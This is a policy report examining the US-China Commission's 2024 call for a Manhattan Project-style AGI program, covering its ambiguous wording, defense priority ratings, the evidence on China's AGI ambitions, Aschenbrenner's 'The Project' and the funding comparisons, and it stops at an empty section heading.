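# The US-China Commission's 2024 call for a Manhattan Project-style AGI program

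## What the Commission recommended

In its *2024 Annual Report to Congress*, released on 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) urged Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI loosely means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The Manhattan Project was the secret American effort that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The Commission is an advisory body that Congress created in October 2000 to study how trade and economic ties with China affect American security, and to report on the subject every year.

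The leaders of the two parties in the House and the Senate each choose three of the Commission's twelve members, so neither party has a majority. Cleveland (2024), in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, thanked the Republican senator Mitch McConnell for appointing her in 2009. The commissioners cannot spend money on a program, write rules or make Congress vote, but some of the Commission's past proposals have become law. In USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), they recall that Congress adopted many of its 2017 proposals on screening foreign investment in a 2018 statute. This is the Commission's own account, and it concerns changes to an existing screening committee, so it is little evidence of the odds of a whole new national program. 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), an article on a Shanghai news site that draws on Reuters,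 quotes the China technology analyst Denis Simon, who thinks Beijing sees the Commission as a player in policy rather than a neutral finder of facts.

USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) contains 32 recommendations. According to its executive summary, the commissioners held six public hearings and heard 59 expert witnesses. One hearing dealt with emerging technologies, while the rest covered topics such as consumer products, the Middle East and Chinese stockpiling. All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report and send it to Congress. Because they voted on the whole package, the result shows that no commissioner disliked the AGI proposal enough to oppose the report over it, but not that all twelve endorsed the proposal.

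The commissioners also marked ten of the 32 as key recommendations and listed the AGI program first. The second would end duty-free entry for parcels worth less than $800. In the letter accompanying the report, Cleveland and her vice chair, Reva Price, call all ten "the most important for congressional action" and do not rank them, though press coverage understandably called the AGI program the Commission's top recommendation. In her statement on the day of release, Cleveland discussed competition in AI, export controls, import controls and reviews of outbound investment, but did not mention the AGI program.

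### The text, clause by clause

In the opening clause, the Commission asks Congress to "establish and fund" a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability." Racing and acquiring are different aims, since winning a race means getting there before somebody else, while acquiring a capability means possessing it. It is unclear whether the Commission wanted a government agency or a company under contract to possess AGI. Further down, the Commission writes of "U.S. AGI leadership," a third aim that might need no program at all. The Commission judged in the same report that the United States led in most of the ingredients of AI, so on one reading of "leadership" the country had already met that goal on the day of publication, even though nobody had yet acquired AGI.

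The definition of AGI has a similar problem. The Commission describes systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and then adds that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task." The first half describes parity with people, while the second describes what most writers call superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best human experts in every field. A system that could do everything a competent lawyer, engineer or accountant does, but lost to the best mathematicians at mathematics, would meet the first half and not the second. Because the two halves are joined by "and", a strict reading requires both. That makes the first half redundant, since any system that beats the sharpest minds at every task is also as good as people in every domain. Yet the Commission says AGI is "generally" defined this way, although general usage is closer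 to parity.

The difference would matter a good deal in practice, because a program needs a criterion for completion. A contractor paid to deliver "AGI" could present a system that matches humans years before one that surpasses them, if the second came at all. The Commission has not resolved this since. Luong, one of its policy analysts, repeats both halves of the 2024 definition in *Two Loops* (2026). Luong also notes that the Chinese term commonly translated as "artificial general intelligence" refers in Chinese documents to broadly capable AI, without equating it to human intelligence. American and Chinese officials could therefore use what looks like the same term for different goals.

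At the time of release, MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, quoted the definition as saying that AGI would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task." The executive summary now on the Commission's website and Luong's paper both use "surpass" instead. "Usurp" looks like a slip that the Commission probably corrected after release, though it is unclear when. The definition is ambiguous with either word.

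Two specific actions follow the definition. The first is to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", along with funding, for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others." Ordinarily a federal agency may not promise to pay a supplier more than Congress has already appropriated, which is a problem when the supplier needs years to build something. Multiyear authority lets the agency commit to several years of purchases at once, and the company can use the contract to borrow money and build. The word "leading" suggests that most of the money would go to the big existing firms, though "and others" would allow some to go elsewhere.

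### What a DX rating does

The other action is for Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX Rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem." The Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which the Commerce Department runs under the Defense Production Act of 1950, lets the government rate certain urgent purchase orders as DO or the higher DX. A supplier that cannot meet all its delivery dates must fill DX orders first, then DO orders, then unrated ones such as ordinary commercial orders, no matter which customer signed first.

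Suppose a chip supplier can ship 10,000 AI chips in June but has accepted three orders totaling 15,000, all due at the end of that month. A cloud company ordered 6,000 in January, without a rating. A defense contractor placed a DO-rated order for 5,000 in March, and a contractor for the AGI program placed a DX-rated order for 4,000 in April.

| Order | Chips ordered | June shipment | June shipment if the DX order were for 8,000 |
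|---|---|---|---|
| AGI program (DX) | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Defense contractor (DO) | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Cloud company (unrated) | 6,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The cloud company was first in line but has to wait for 5,000 of its 6,000 chips. If the AGI program had doubled its order, the cloud company would get no chips in June and the defense contractor would also be short. If the supplier could have met all three dates, it would have had no reason to change anything. The rating changes who gets chips first but does not by itself increase the supply.

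The cloud company whose order is delayed may well be training advanced models itself, which would make it the sort of firm the Commission wants the government to fund. The government could give that company's order a DX rating too, since the phrase "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" is broad enough to allow it and might also cover transformers and cooling equipment. But when two orders have the same rating, the supplier goes by the required delivery date, so a DX rating gives less of an advantage as more orders carry it. Geography also limits the system. It binds suppliers in the United States, but a chip plant in Taiwan, where much of the world's advanced chipmaking takes place, has no duty under American law to put a DX order first.

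### What the text leaves out

The Commission does not specify a budget, timetable or lead agency. It mentions the secretary of defense only as the official who would assign the rating. It proposes no rules for protecting the research or the finished model from theft, even though its report accuses China, the rival the program is meant to outpace, of stealing intellectual property. It also proposes no safety requirements, so nobody would have to test the system or show that people could still correct it or switch it off.

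The commissioners described the AGI program in less detail than several other items on the same list, so the brevity of recommendations to Congress probably doesn't explain the gaps. In the tenth recommendation, they want the Director of National Intelligence to assess within 180 days how well US agencies could spot Chinese preparations for war, and they specify what the assessment should cover. In the fourth, they want certain export license details to reach congressional committees within 30 days. They also list the tasks of a new office to oversee American investment in China. The AGI program would presumably cost far more than any of these measures.

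Some of the recommendation's vagueness was deliberate. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, wanted to launch a "strategic North Star project." He told Axios in February 2025 that carrying it out "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies", and that the Commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch." He said that when he proposed the idea to his colleagues, he told them to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies to warn them that China was further ahead than they had thought. By the time of the interview, the Chinese company DeepSeek had produced a surprise of roughly that kind.

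As Kuiken described it, the proposal looks more like a very large procurement effort than a government laboratory. He argued that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program were "all contracts with industry." Under this model, the companies would presumably keep their researchers and data centers, while the government would pay and set the goal. The recommendation's wording allows for this, but also for something much more centralized, such as the government-led push for superintelligence that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had sketched in an essay series that June. A member of Congress drafting a bill would have had to choose between them.

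### The recommendations of 2025 and 2026

The Commission's public list of recommendations for 2025 no longer included the AGI program. Its first key recommendation was to create a single agency for economic statecraft by combining the offices in the Commerce, Treasury, State and Defense departments that enforce export controls and sanctions. On AI, the Commission asked for tracking technology in export-controlled chips and a rule that would let Chinese customers rent some advanced chips through the cloud but not buy them. It also asked for a task force on robots and other autonomous systems. These proposals are mostly about holding China back or keeping up with it in robotics.

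The Commission's nearest equivalent to the 2024 proposal was about quantum computing. The commissioners asked Congress to adopt a national goal called "Quantum First", to be reached by 2030, and Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) led with that proposal. Quantum computers use the physics of very small things to solve certain problems, including codebreaking, that ordinary computers can't. The reasoning resembles Kuiken's pitch. The commissioners presume that China "is actively racing" toward a codebreaking quantum computer and probably hiding its best work, and they warn that a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain for whoever gets there first, could have "irreversible strategic consequences." This time the proposal included a target year, three named uses (cryptography, drug discovery and materials science) and a new institute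 for quantum software, but it still specified no sum of money, only "significant funding."

One of the Commission's 2025 recommendations is secret. USCC's *Recommendations* lists it as Key Recommendation II and discloses only that it concerns "U.S.-China advanced technology competition"; the rest is in a classified annex. The commissioners could have renewed the AGI call there, perhaps in more detail, but there is no public evidence that they did, and the description would also fit many other proposals.

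Kuiken, who had sponsored the idea, was vice chair by 2026, but he was publicly promoting a different proposal. In August 2026, when the Commission released a report on how China collects and trades data, he called for a national data strategy and described it as "our most important recommendation", according to 观察者网, which carried the remark in Chinese. He may have meant the most important one in that report, so the remark isn't necessarily a judgment on AGI. The staff's thinking had also been shifting. In March of that year, Luong wrote about a Chinese theory that countries win leadership in AI through wide adoption and steady improvement, "not through a single breakthrough model". If that theory is even partly right, a crash program aimed at one breakthrough seems a less obvious priority than it did in 2024.

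USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out on 18 November, with one chapter on data and another on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology from chips to finished models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a news summary in Chinese, reports 30 recommendations, ten of them key. (The Commission had asked Congress the year before to restore Radio Free Asia's funding.) According to the summary, the commissioners want independent security reviews before anyone uses Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in critical infrastructure, national security work or other sensitive settings. Companies that export advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sale does not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs. An "American Data Initiative" would coordinate federal data management.

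The Commission most likely did not renew its call for a Manhattan Project-style AGI program in 2026, at least not as one of its ten key recommendations. The summary does not include such a program. An article of that length cannot cover all thirty recommendations, so the omission is not proof, but the reporter put AI in the headline and included details such as chip packaging, and would probably have mentioned a renewed call.

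## The argument for racing and the evidence about China

The Commission never set out its full argument for racing to AGI. The recommendation appears in Chapter 3 of the 2024 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, where the next item on the list is about Chinese biotechnology companies. Some of the reasoning is in the chapter and some is in remarks that commissioners made to reporters. A reader has to supply the rest. The argument seems to need five premises:

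1. A concentrated effort can produce AGI soon. The Commission implies this by asking for a program.
2. Whoever gets AGI first gains a lasting advantage. The commissioners write something close to this about key technologies in general, and Michael Kuiken has said it about AGI.
3. China is racing for AGI, or may surprise the United States. Commissioners have said so, but outside the report.
4. Private companies will not secure the lead without a federal program. The request for federal money and contracts implies this.
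5. Coming second is worse than the dangers of racing. Kuiken implied as much when he told Axios that he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese one.

The case for hurrying depends on three assumptions all being true. If AGI is decades away, there is no rush. If a lead doesn't last, getting there first is worth little. If nobody else is racing to build AGI, the United States can take its time.

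### How soon, and by which route

The commissioners gave no date for AGI and cited no forecast. Kuiken told Axios only that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed." Expert forecasts had shortened considerably by then. William Hannas, a former CIA officer who tracks Chinese science at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described an older survey in *Testimony before the House Committee on the Judiciary* (2023). The median forecast for AGI was 28 years among Chinese AI scientists and 76 years among American ones. By the time of the testimony, some estimates were one to three years, depending on the definition of AGI.

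Progress since then has mostly supported short timelines. By late 2026, AI agents could often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had solved some famous open problems in mathematics. The claim that AGI is coming soon is therefore easier to accept now than in November 2024, at least for the human-level half of the Commission's definition.

Whether a "concentrated effort" would work depends on what AGI still needs. Government money can help if the shortage is of chips and electricity, but it helps less if AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet. Hannas's testimony supports the claim that China wants AGI, but it complicates this part of the Commission's case. Hannas described Chinese scientists pursuing at least three routes: training large models on huge amounts of data; "brain-inspired" AI, which turns mathematical descriptions of brain processes into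 algorithms; and connecting human brains directly to computers. Some 30 Chinese laboratories and centers were working on the second. If either of the last two routes were the way to AGI, a program that bought computing power from the leading American AI and cloud companies would be funding the wrong approach. That looks unlikely so far, because the Chinese systems that come closest to the American ones in 2026 are ordinary large language models.

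### What the Commission found about Chinese AI

In Chapter 3, the commissioners describe the two countries as "neck-and-neck" across AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries together, and add that the leader varies with the technology. The phrase is therefore weaker support for a race to AGI than it sounds. In batteries, where the balance was very different from that in AI, six Chinese producers had 77 percent of the world's production capacity in 2022, against 6 percent for the United States.

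| Ingredient of AI | Who led in 2024 | Evidence the Commission cites |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | United States and its partners | Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass production of the most advanced logic chips |
| Computing power | United States | Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 67 percent of the global cloud market, and China's big three about 8 percent |
| Models | United States | Industry insiders put China at least a year behind, and Alibaba's chairman said at least two |
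| Data | Mixed | China had more data on behavior and public spaces, while American data were better and more diverse |
| Top 2 percent of researchers | United States, by a shrinking margin | 57 percent worked in the United States and 12 percent in China in 2022, compared with 65 and under 3 percent in 2019 |

Some evidence in the chapter was more favorable to China. By June 2024, analysts thought models from the Chinese companies Baidu and Zhipu had matched GPT-4 on some measures. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, so even this implies a lag of about 15 months. But the Commission quotes the China specialists Paul Triolo and Kendra Schaefer, who thought buying advanced chips on the American scale was "largely out of reach" for Chinese firms. The commissioners judged that China, on its own and with current technology, was unlikely to catch up in making high-end AI chips in quantity.

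As evidence of China's intent, the Commission cites state spending and a 2017 government plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. One estimate in the chapter puts state-led investment in semiconductors at more than $150 billion since 2014. The commissioners also note that China built an atomic bomb by 1964 through a national crash program, Project 596. This is decent evidence that Beijing wants a strong AI industry and could organize a crash program, but weak evidence that it had chosen to build AGI.

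Much of the detail suggests that China's AI effort is more scattered. About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models in mid-2024, and Baidu's chief executive complained that there were "too many" and that they were wasting computing power. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Luong (2024), then at CSET, reported that one of China's two largest funders of basic research had announced in December 2023 that it planned six generative AI projects. Luong also described corruption, waste and poor coordination in the state funds that steer private investment. Many regions had set up AI funds despite having few local AI companies.

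The chapter's evidence about China's military concerns specific uses of AI. Of almost 2,000 contracts the Chinese military awarded between April and November 2020, 119 appeared to be directly related to AI, and the largest group was for autonomous vehicles. The Commission warns that this sample is small and predates ChatGPT. The contracts would not reveal a secret AGI project if one existed, but they provide the chapter's only count of Chinese military AI purchases.

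### Whether China is racing for AGI

When the report came out, the commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely objected the same day in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete. Lovely wrote that the report mentions AGI only where the Commission recommends racing to build it, and that nothing in the report supports Helberg's statement. This is true of Chapter 3, which covers AI for roughly 25 pages, from chips to robot dogs with rifles, without discussing AGI.

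Lovely's counts are less reliable. Lovely counts 344 endnotes in the whole report, but Chapter 3 alone has 626. Lovely also complains that the Commission refers "multiple times" to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, but the name appears only once in the chapter's pages on AI. Lovely describes other errors accurately. The commissioners call OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company, and write that generative models "transmit algorithms into text", which doesn't mean anything. These errors suggest that nobody with technical knowledge read the draft closely, but they have little bearing on whether the Commission is right about China's plans.

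Lovely also offers some evidence that China was not racing. The 2017 plan set a target of one trillion yuan for the AI industry's size in 2030. Lovely converts this to about $190 billion in today's dollars and notes that one market forecast for China was $155 billion. At the Commission's exchange rate, the target is nearer $138 billion. A target of that size suggests ordinary industrial growth. The article also quotes Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, who called a Communist Party document of July 2024 the clearest sign yet that worries about AI safety had reached the top leadership. Days before the report came out, Xi Jinping met President Biden in Lima and reportedly called for more dialogue, treating AI as a shared global challenge like climate change.

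One reply is that public statements prove little about private aims. A government with a secret AGI program would probably also talk about dialogue, and a plan from 2017 is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted after ChatGPT's release. Lovely accepts some of this and advises skepticism about the official statements. But the reply weakens the Commission's case at least as much as Lovely's, because the 2017 plan is the Commission's main evidence of China's ambitions. The official record is also ambiguous. In a 2021 paper for the United Nations, the Chinese government urged countries not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI, but left room for uses in "legitimate national defense".

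The Commission's discussion of AI left out better evidence for Helberg's claim. A year earlier, Hannas had told Congress that China had a "declared intent" to create AGI and gain a "first mover advantage" over other nations. One effort he described was the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with a planned staff of 1,000. Its director, Zhu Songchun, formerly of the University of California, Los Angeles, came close to calling for a Chinese Manhattan Project when he put the pursuit of AGI on a par with China's development of nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and satellites.

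The strength of this evidence depends partly on translation. Luong later described a looser Chinese usage of "general artificial intelligence", so an institute with that term in its name may not be aiming at human-level AI. Zhu's comparison is one that a scientist seeking support for a large program would be expected to make, and it doesn't show that the leadership agreed. Hannas's team considered China's AGI programs "highly credible", but that is a judgment about the research, and a country can do serious research on AGI without racing to build it.

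Lovely got a very different account from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, whose comment Obsolete reprinted. Gwern summarized what Steve Hsu had said on a podcast after meeting investors, officials and researchers in China in 2024. Hsu had found no Chinese Manhattan Project and no interest in building one. He said nobody wanted to spend a billion dollars on training a single model without explicit approval from top leaders, and people were quietly confident that China could catch up a few years after any American breakthrough. This evidence is only suggestive, because it is a secondhand summary of private conversations.

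Gwern describes Hsu as a longtime China hawk who had been predicting that China would overtake the West. This makes the report of indifference more believable than it would be from a dove.

Lovely compares the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when defense officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large military buildup. By Lovely's account, new intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles while the Americans had dozens. The comparison is fair as a warning about acting on an unproven claim, but the missile gap turned out to be false, whereas Helberg's claim was unsupported. An intention to build AGI is also much harder to check than the number of missiles, which a spy satellite can count.

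### Assuming surprise

Kuiken advised his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them. This advice has some merit even without proof that China is racing, because if a surprise would be a disaster, even a modest chance of one justifies some precautions.

The assumption doesn't show how much precaution is warranted. It also can't be proved wrong, because a lack of evidence for a Chinese AGI program could always be taken to mean that intelligence agencies had missed something. Americans who followed the same rule in 1960 would have kept building missiles after the missile gap had disappeared.

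The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), the transcript of a February 2024 hearing held before Kuiken was listed as a member, contains a milder example. Helberg asked two witnesses whether the Chinese military was training AI models to target Americans with propaganda. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of the RAND Corporation could not point to public research on it but would not have been surprised. Jacob Stokes of the think tank CNAS thought it "prudent to assume that they are" but admitted that there was no good public information. Stokes had warned in his written testimony, CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024), that Chinese military uses of AI were "still shrouded in secrecy."

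Stokes's assumption was modest, since armies try out new software all the time. Assuming a hidden Chinese program close to AGI is a much bigger step, because such a program would probably need a great many advanced chips, and the Commission itself found that China was short of them. The chapter does describe Chinese companies renting restricted American chips through foreign cloud services, but the shortage still made a complete surprise less likely.

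Faced with the same uncertainty, both CSET researchers instead asked for better information. Luong's first recommendation to the Commission was that policymakers get accurate, evidence-based assessments of China's technology. Hannas, who was more alarmed, called American monitoring of foreign science "pathetic" and wanted a national center to do it properly. Such a center would cost far less than an AGI program and would help policymakers judge whether the country needed that program.

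### The American lead after DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step. In DeepSeek's own tests it did about as well as OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had first shown publicly four months earlier. The estimates in Chapter 3 had put China one or two years behind. Kuiken was right that China could surprise people. Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair at the time, told Axios that the timing was "really quite helpful" because the new administration was considering tighter export controls.

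However, although DeepSeek showed that a Chinese company was surprisingly good, it did not reveal a state crash program. The company grew out of a hedge fund. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that its goal was AGI, so at least one Chinese company was openly trying to build it, as OpenAI was. The claim that "China is racing towards AGI" is therefore reasonable for some Chinese companies but remains unproven for the Chinese government.

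In Chapter 3, the commissioners trace part of China's earlier progress to American models that anyone could download and build on. They cite a February 2024 New York Times report that Chinese companies were relying "almost entirely" on underlying systems from the United States. At a conference in Shanghai that July, a dozen technologists and researchers at Chinese companies called open-source technology a key reason for the country's rapid progress. This evidence doesn't establish how much of DeepSeek's success came from its own work.

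Neither explanation for how Chinese companies keep up supports the case for racing very well. If they mainly build on American work, they will find it hard to get ahead, so China is less likely to reach AGI first. But an American lead would also be short-lived, because rivals can learn from anything the public can use. If Chinese companies rely mainly on their own skill, they could well reach AGI first, but there is even less reason to expect the winner's lead to last.

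### What a short lead would buy

The Commission opens Chapter 3 by claiming that a lead in key technologies, especially those with first-mover advantages, will tip the balance of power and bring economic benefits "far into the 21st century." Kuiken went further at a hearing on the report, saying that if China reached AGI first, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" (The Washington Times, 2024). Neither the chapter nor Kuiken's quoted remarks explain why the advantage would last.

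Helberg had argued at the Commission's February hearing that because China has about four times as many people as the United States, its economy could be four times as large if it became equally productive. "So parity means the West is losing," he said. But productivity depends on how well a whole economy uses technology, and inventing a technology first doesn't guarantee using it well. If China reached parity three months or even three years after an American breakthrough, the problem Helberg described would remain. His argument calls for a permanent lead, which winning one race would not provide.

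The chapter also contains a good example of a follower winning. The Chinese carmaker BYD sold more battery-powered cars than Tesla in the last quarter of 2023, years after Tesla had made such cars famous. Gwern used the same two companies to describe how Hsu's contacts expected the Chinese to make the money from AGI even though Americans would get the credit in history books.

A stronger argument for the second premise is that AGI could speed up AI research itself. Suppose an American company is three months ahead of a Chinese rival when AI makes its research ten times as fast. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the American company has done 30 months' worth of research at the old speed, and the gap remains that large after the rival speeds up too. With a twofold speed-up, the gap would be only six months' worth. A shortage of chips could slow the leader down, and theft or imitation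 could help the rival catch up. So a short lead might matter a great deal, but only if the acceleration is large and the leader can keep its work secret. The Commission did not make this argument, and it proposed no security rules for the program.

The recommendation does not cover what the government should do after acquiring AGI. Gwern asked what the United States would do with a year or two as the only country with AGI. It could hack Chinese AI projects to hold them back, try to have the United Nations ban rival systems and enforce the ban with air strikes, sell China access, or simply enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. The first two options could start a war, and the others would not keep China behind for long. A lead of a few months would leave much less time to choose.

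## What a Manhattan Project for AGI would mean

The Commission asked for a "Manhattan Project-like program" without specifying which parts of the Manhattan Project it wanted to copy. People use the name for almost any large, urgent effort. In 2009 the House voted down a "New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence", and *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, uses the name for research on AI risks.

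The original Manhattan Project was more specific. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a Congressional Research Service report, describes it. The Army ran the project under General Leslie Groves, and everyone in charge knew what they were trying to make. The War Department discouraged members of Congress from asking questions, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the project close to a blank check while knowing almost nothing about the work. The government was the only customer and owned the bombs, while companies such as DuPont built and ran much of the industrial plant under contract. The project also had a AAA priority rating that forced suppliers to put its needs first, according to *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI.

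The Commission's text clearly includes the contracts and the DX priority rating. It doesn't mention a commander or secrecy, and it leaves open who would own the result.

The Manhattan Project's clear goal may be its hardest feature to copy. When scientists tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, they could see that it worked. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. As the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man offered a definition or a test. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which AI agents explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goals themselves, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.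 If Huang is right, the government could already buy access to AGI, though the Commission presumably wanted more than that.

Stine examined whether the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program were good models for energy research, and found fundamental differences. Each project had one goal and one customer, the government. Energy research had several goals that could conflict, and private buyers had to want the results. AGI looks more like energy research by this test. The government would have its own uses for AGI, but AI companies also sell to businesses and the public. If a program kept the results for the government, officials would have to decide what happened to those customers.

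### Aschenbrenner's "The Project"

A few months before the Commission's report, Leopold Aschenbrenner had written about more of these details than the Commission did. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness", he predicted that the US government would end up in charge of building superintelligence. He called his main claim "not normative, but descriptive," but most of the chapter gives reasons why no private company should do the job, so it is also an argument for the project.

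Aschenbrenner's first worry was theft. A trained model is a large file of numbers, known as its weights, and anyone who steals the file has a copy of the AI. He thought a startup probably could not protect the weights if stealing them became the top priority of China's spies, and that security alone was almost reason enough for a government project. He also didn't want a chief executive to command what he expected to be the most powerful weapon in the world. He noted that the labs' special governance structures had collapsed the first time they were tested, presumably referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman, who returned within days. He also worried that competing companies might neglect safety in the final rush, when somebody would have to make very hard decisions every week.

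Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027, the project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028, and superintelligence to arrive by 2030. It is too early to say whether he was wrong, since the period in which he expected the project to start has only just begun.

Aschenbrenner did not think the government had to nationalize the labs. He compared the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and suggested a joint venture between the labs, the big cloud companies and the government. The labs would "more-or-less 'voluntarily'" merge. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, where they would accept strict vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. He admitted that private companies would still have a larger role than they do in nuclear weapons, where they make parts but are never allowed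 to possess a finished weapon.

Groves had kept Congress in the dark about the wartime project, but Aschenbrenner thought Congress should be involved in an AGI project and suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

| Feature | Manhattan Project | The recommendation | "The Project" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | The Army | Not specified | A government chain of command |
| Secrecy | Extreme, even toward Congress | Not mentioned | Extreme for researchers, but with a role for Congress |
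| Control of the result | Government | Unclear | Government for military uses, companies later for civilian ones |
| Role of companies | Contractors | Contractors | Partners in a joint venture |
| Priority | AAA rating | DX rating | An economy on a wartime footing |
| Goal | An atomic bomb | AGI, ambiguously defined | Superintelligence |
| Allies | Britain and Canada took part | Not mentioned | A close alliance of democracies, plus an offer to other countries |

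Aschenbrenner modeled the alliance on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed to pool their work on the bomb and not to use it without each other's consent. He wanted to include Britain for the research company DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea for their chipmaking. Other countries, including non-democracies, would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

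The recommendation and "The Project" share the wartime model and the race with China, but the Commission left out most of Aschenbrenner's rationale for a project. His argument therefore gives weaker support to the Commission's. If Chinese spies can copy the model weights, a program that pays American companies to go faster also speeds up China.

Some evidence supports the worry about theft. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*, report that security researchers used Anthropic's model Claude to break into OpenAI and gained access to many of its algorithmic secrets. A foreign intelligence service could probably do the same. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes a stronger claim, which is hard for outsiders to check, that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier labs, the companies that train the most advanced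 models.

Private labs' failure to keep secrets would not necessarily lead to a government takeover. The online essay *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts Aschenbrenner's premises about fast progress and military importance, but disputes that they lead to a secret national project. It cites electricity, aerospace and the internet, which private companies kept developing even though all three mattered to the military. A commenter replied that those industries had no single choke point. Making a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to produce and easy to monitor, and training an advanced model may similarly require a giant cluster of chips. The comparison seems right for the most expensive models, but it weakens as other developers learn to train comparable models with fewer chips or copy models that others paid to train.

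### Whether the Commission borrowed the idea

The timing fits. Aschenbrenner published the series on 4 June 2024, according to Kannegieter's (2024) review for the legal site Lawfare, and the text of the Commission's report was current as of 11 October. That left four months for the idea to reach the commissioners, and some readers worried about AI safety assumed at the time that it had.

There seems to be no direct evidence that Aschenbrenner's essays influenced the recommendation, only resemblance, timing and observers' guesses. The recommendation doesn't mention him, and Michael Kuiken, who proposed it, explained it to Axios in terms of surprise and a "North Star", apparently without crediting anybody. According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner made the idea widely known.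 Kuiken, a former Senate aide, could have heard it in many places or thought of it himself, since the wartime project is the first comparison most Americans would make.

### Whether the companies need federal money

The Commission's case also assumes that private companies won't secure the lead without a federal program. The cost of the original Manhattan Project offers a rough test of this. Stine put it at $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Prices have risen by roughly half since 2008, so the project would cost about $33 billion today.

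A better measure of national effort is the share of the economy. In its peak year the Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of GDP. With American GDP at roughly $32 trillion in 2026, the same share comes to

0.004 × $32 trillion = $128 billion.

Berg and Ho used the same method in mid-2025 and got about $122 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, collected the 2026 capital spending plans of the largest technology companies from their earnings reports and calls.

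| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Multiple of $128 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 1.7 |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion | 1.6 |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | 1.3 |
| Meta | up to $145 billion | 1.1 |
| Total | up to $740 billion | 5.8 |

The four each plan to spend more this year than a Manhattan Project scaled up to today's economy would spend in its peak year. Together they spend the inflation-adjusted cost of the entire wartime project about every 16 days.

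The comparison somewhat overstates the companies' effort. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, some of the data centers are abroad, and many of the chips will run existing models for customers instead of training new ones. The companies also duplicate one another's work, which a single project would avoid. But even if only a fifth of the money helped to develop more advanced AI, that would still be $148 billion, so a lack of money was not what kept American companies from building AGI in 2026.

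Funding could become a problem later. In the third quarter Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, all had negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more on capital investments than their operations brought in. Microsoft was the exception among the biggest spenders. On 30 October, partly because of this spending, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 stock index lost more than $1 trillion in value. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that several banks expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027, so a collapse in spending is far from certain. But if investors became unwilling to fund it, the multiyear federal contracts that the Commission proposed would matter much more.

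### What a national project could train

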